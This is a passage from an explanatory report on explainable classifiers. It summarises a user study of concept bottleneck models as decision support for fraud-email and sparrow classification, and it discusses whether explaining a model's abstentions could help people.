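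REX judges explanations from a separate explainer, but engineers could train a similar classifier on a self-explainable network's prototype similarities or concept scores. This classifier would complement ordinary abstention, not replace it, because an answer can be right or wrong whether or not its explanation is convincing.

### Whether explanations help people decide

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 705 people in total. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other they distinguished two species of sparrow. Each person classified ten items and received one of four kinds of support. The concept bottleneck used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. Some participants could change a concept and see how the model's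 answer changed.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people can change | 83% | 83% |

The model was right about eight of every ten items. Participants who saw the concepts did better than those without support, but overall not significantly better than those who saw only the model's answer.

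The concepts helped more in some situations. When the model was wrong about an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. On sparrows, participants who changed at least one concept were right 86% of the time, significantly more than the 79% for those who saw only the answer. The participants who changed concepts may have been more motivated, although looking only at such participants made no difference on emails. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. On sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the wrongly detected concepts, along with 5% of the correct ones.

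Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept networks are most likely to help when people find the task difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people use the option to change them. Refused cases might meet the first condition, since cases that are difficult for the model may also be difficult for people. But they could fail the second if the model refuses because the relevant concepts aren't visible in the photograph.

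Neither study tested explained refusals, because the model never abstained in these experiments and the people in the football study rated only explanations of predictions. The sparrow results suggest that refusals could help. The rounded averages imply that participants without support were right on roughly 65–73% of the birds that the model got wrong. When participants were given the model's wrong answer and concepts they could change, they got 60% of them right. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with wrong answers misleading some people. To test whether explaining a refusal helps, researchers would need to compare people who receive only the refusal with people who also see the reasons for it.
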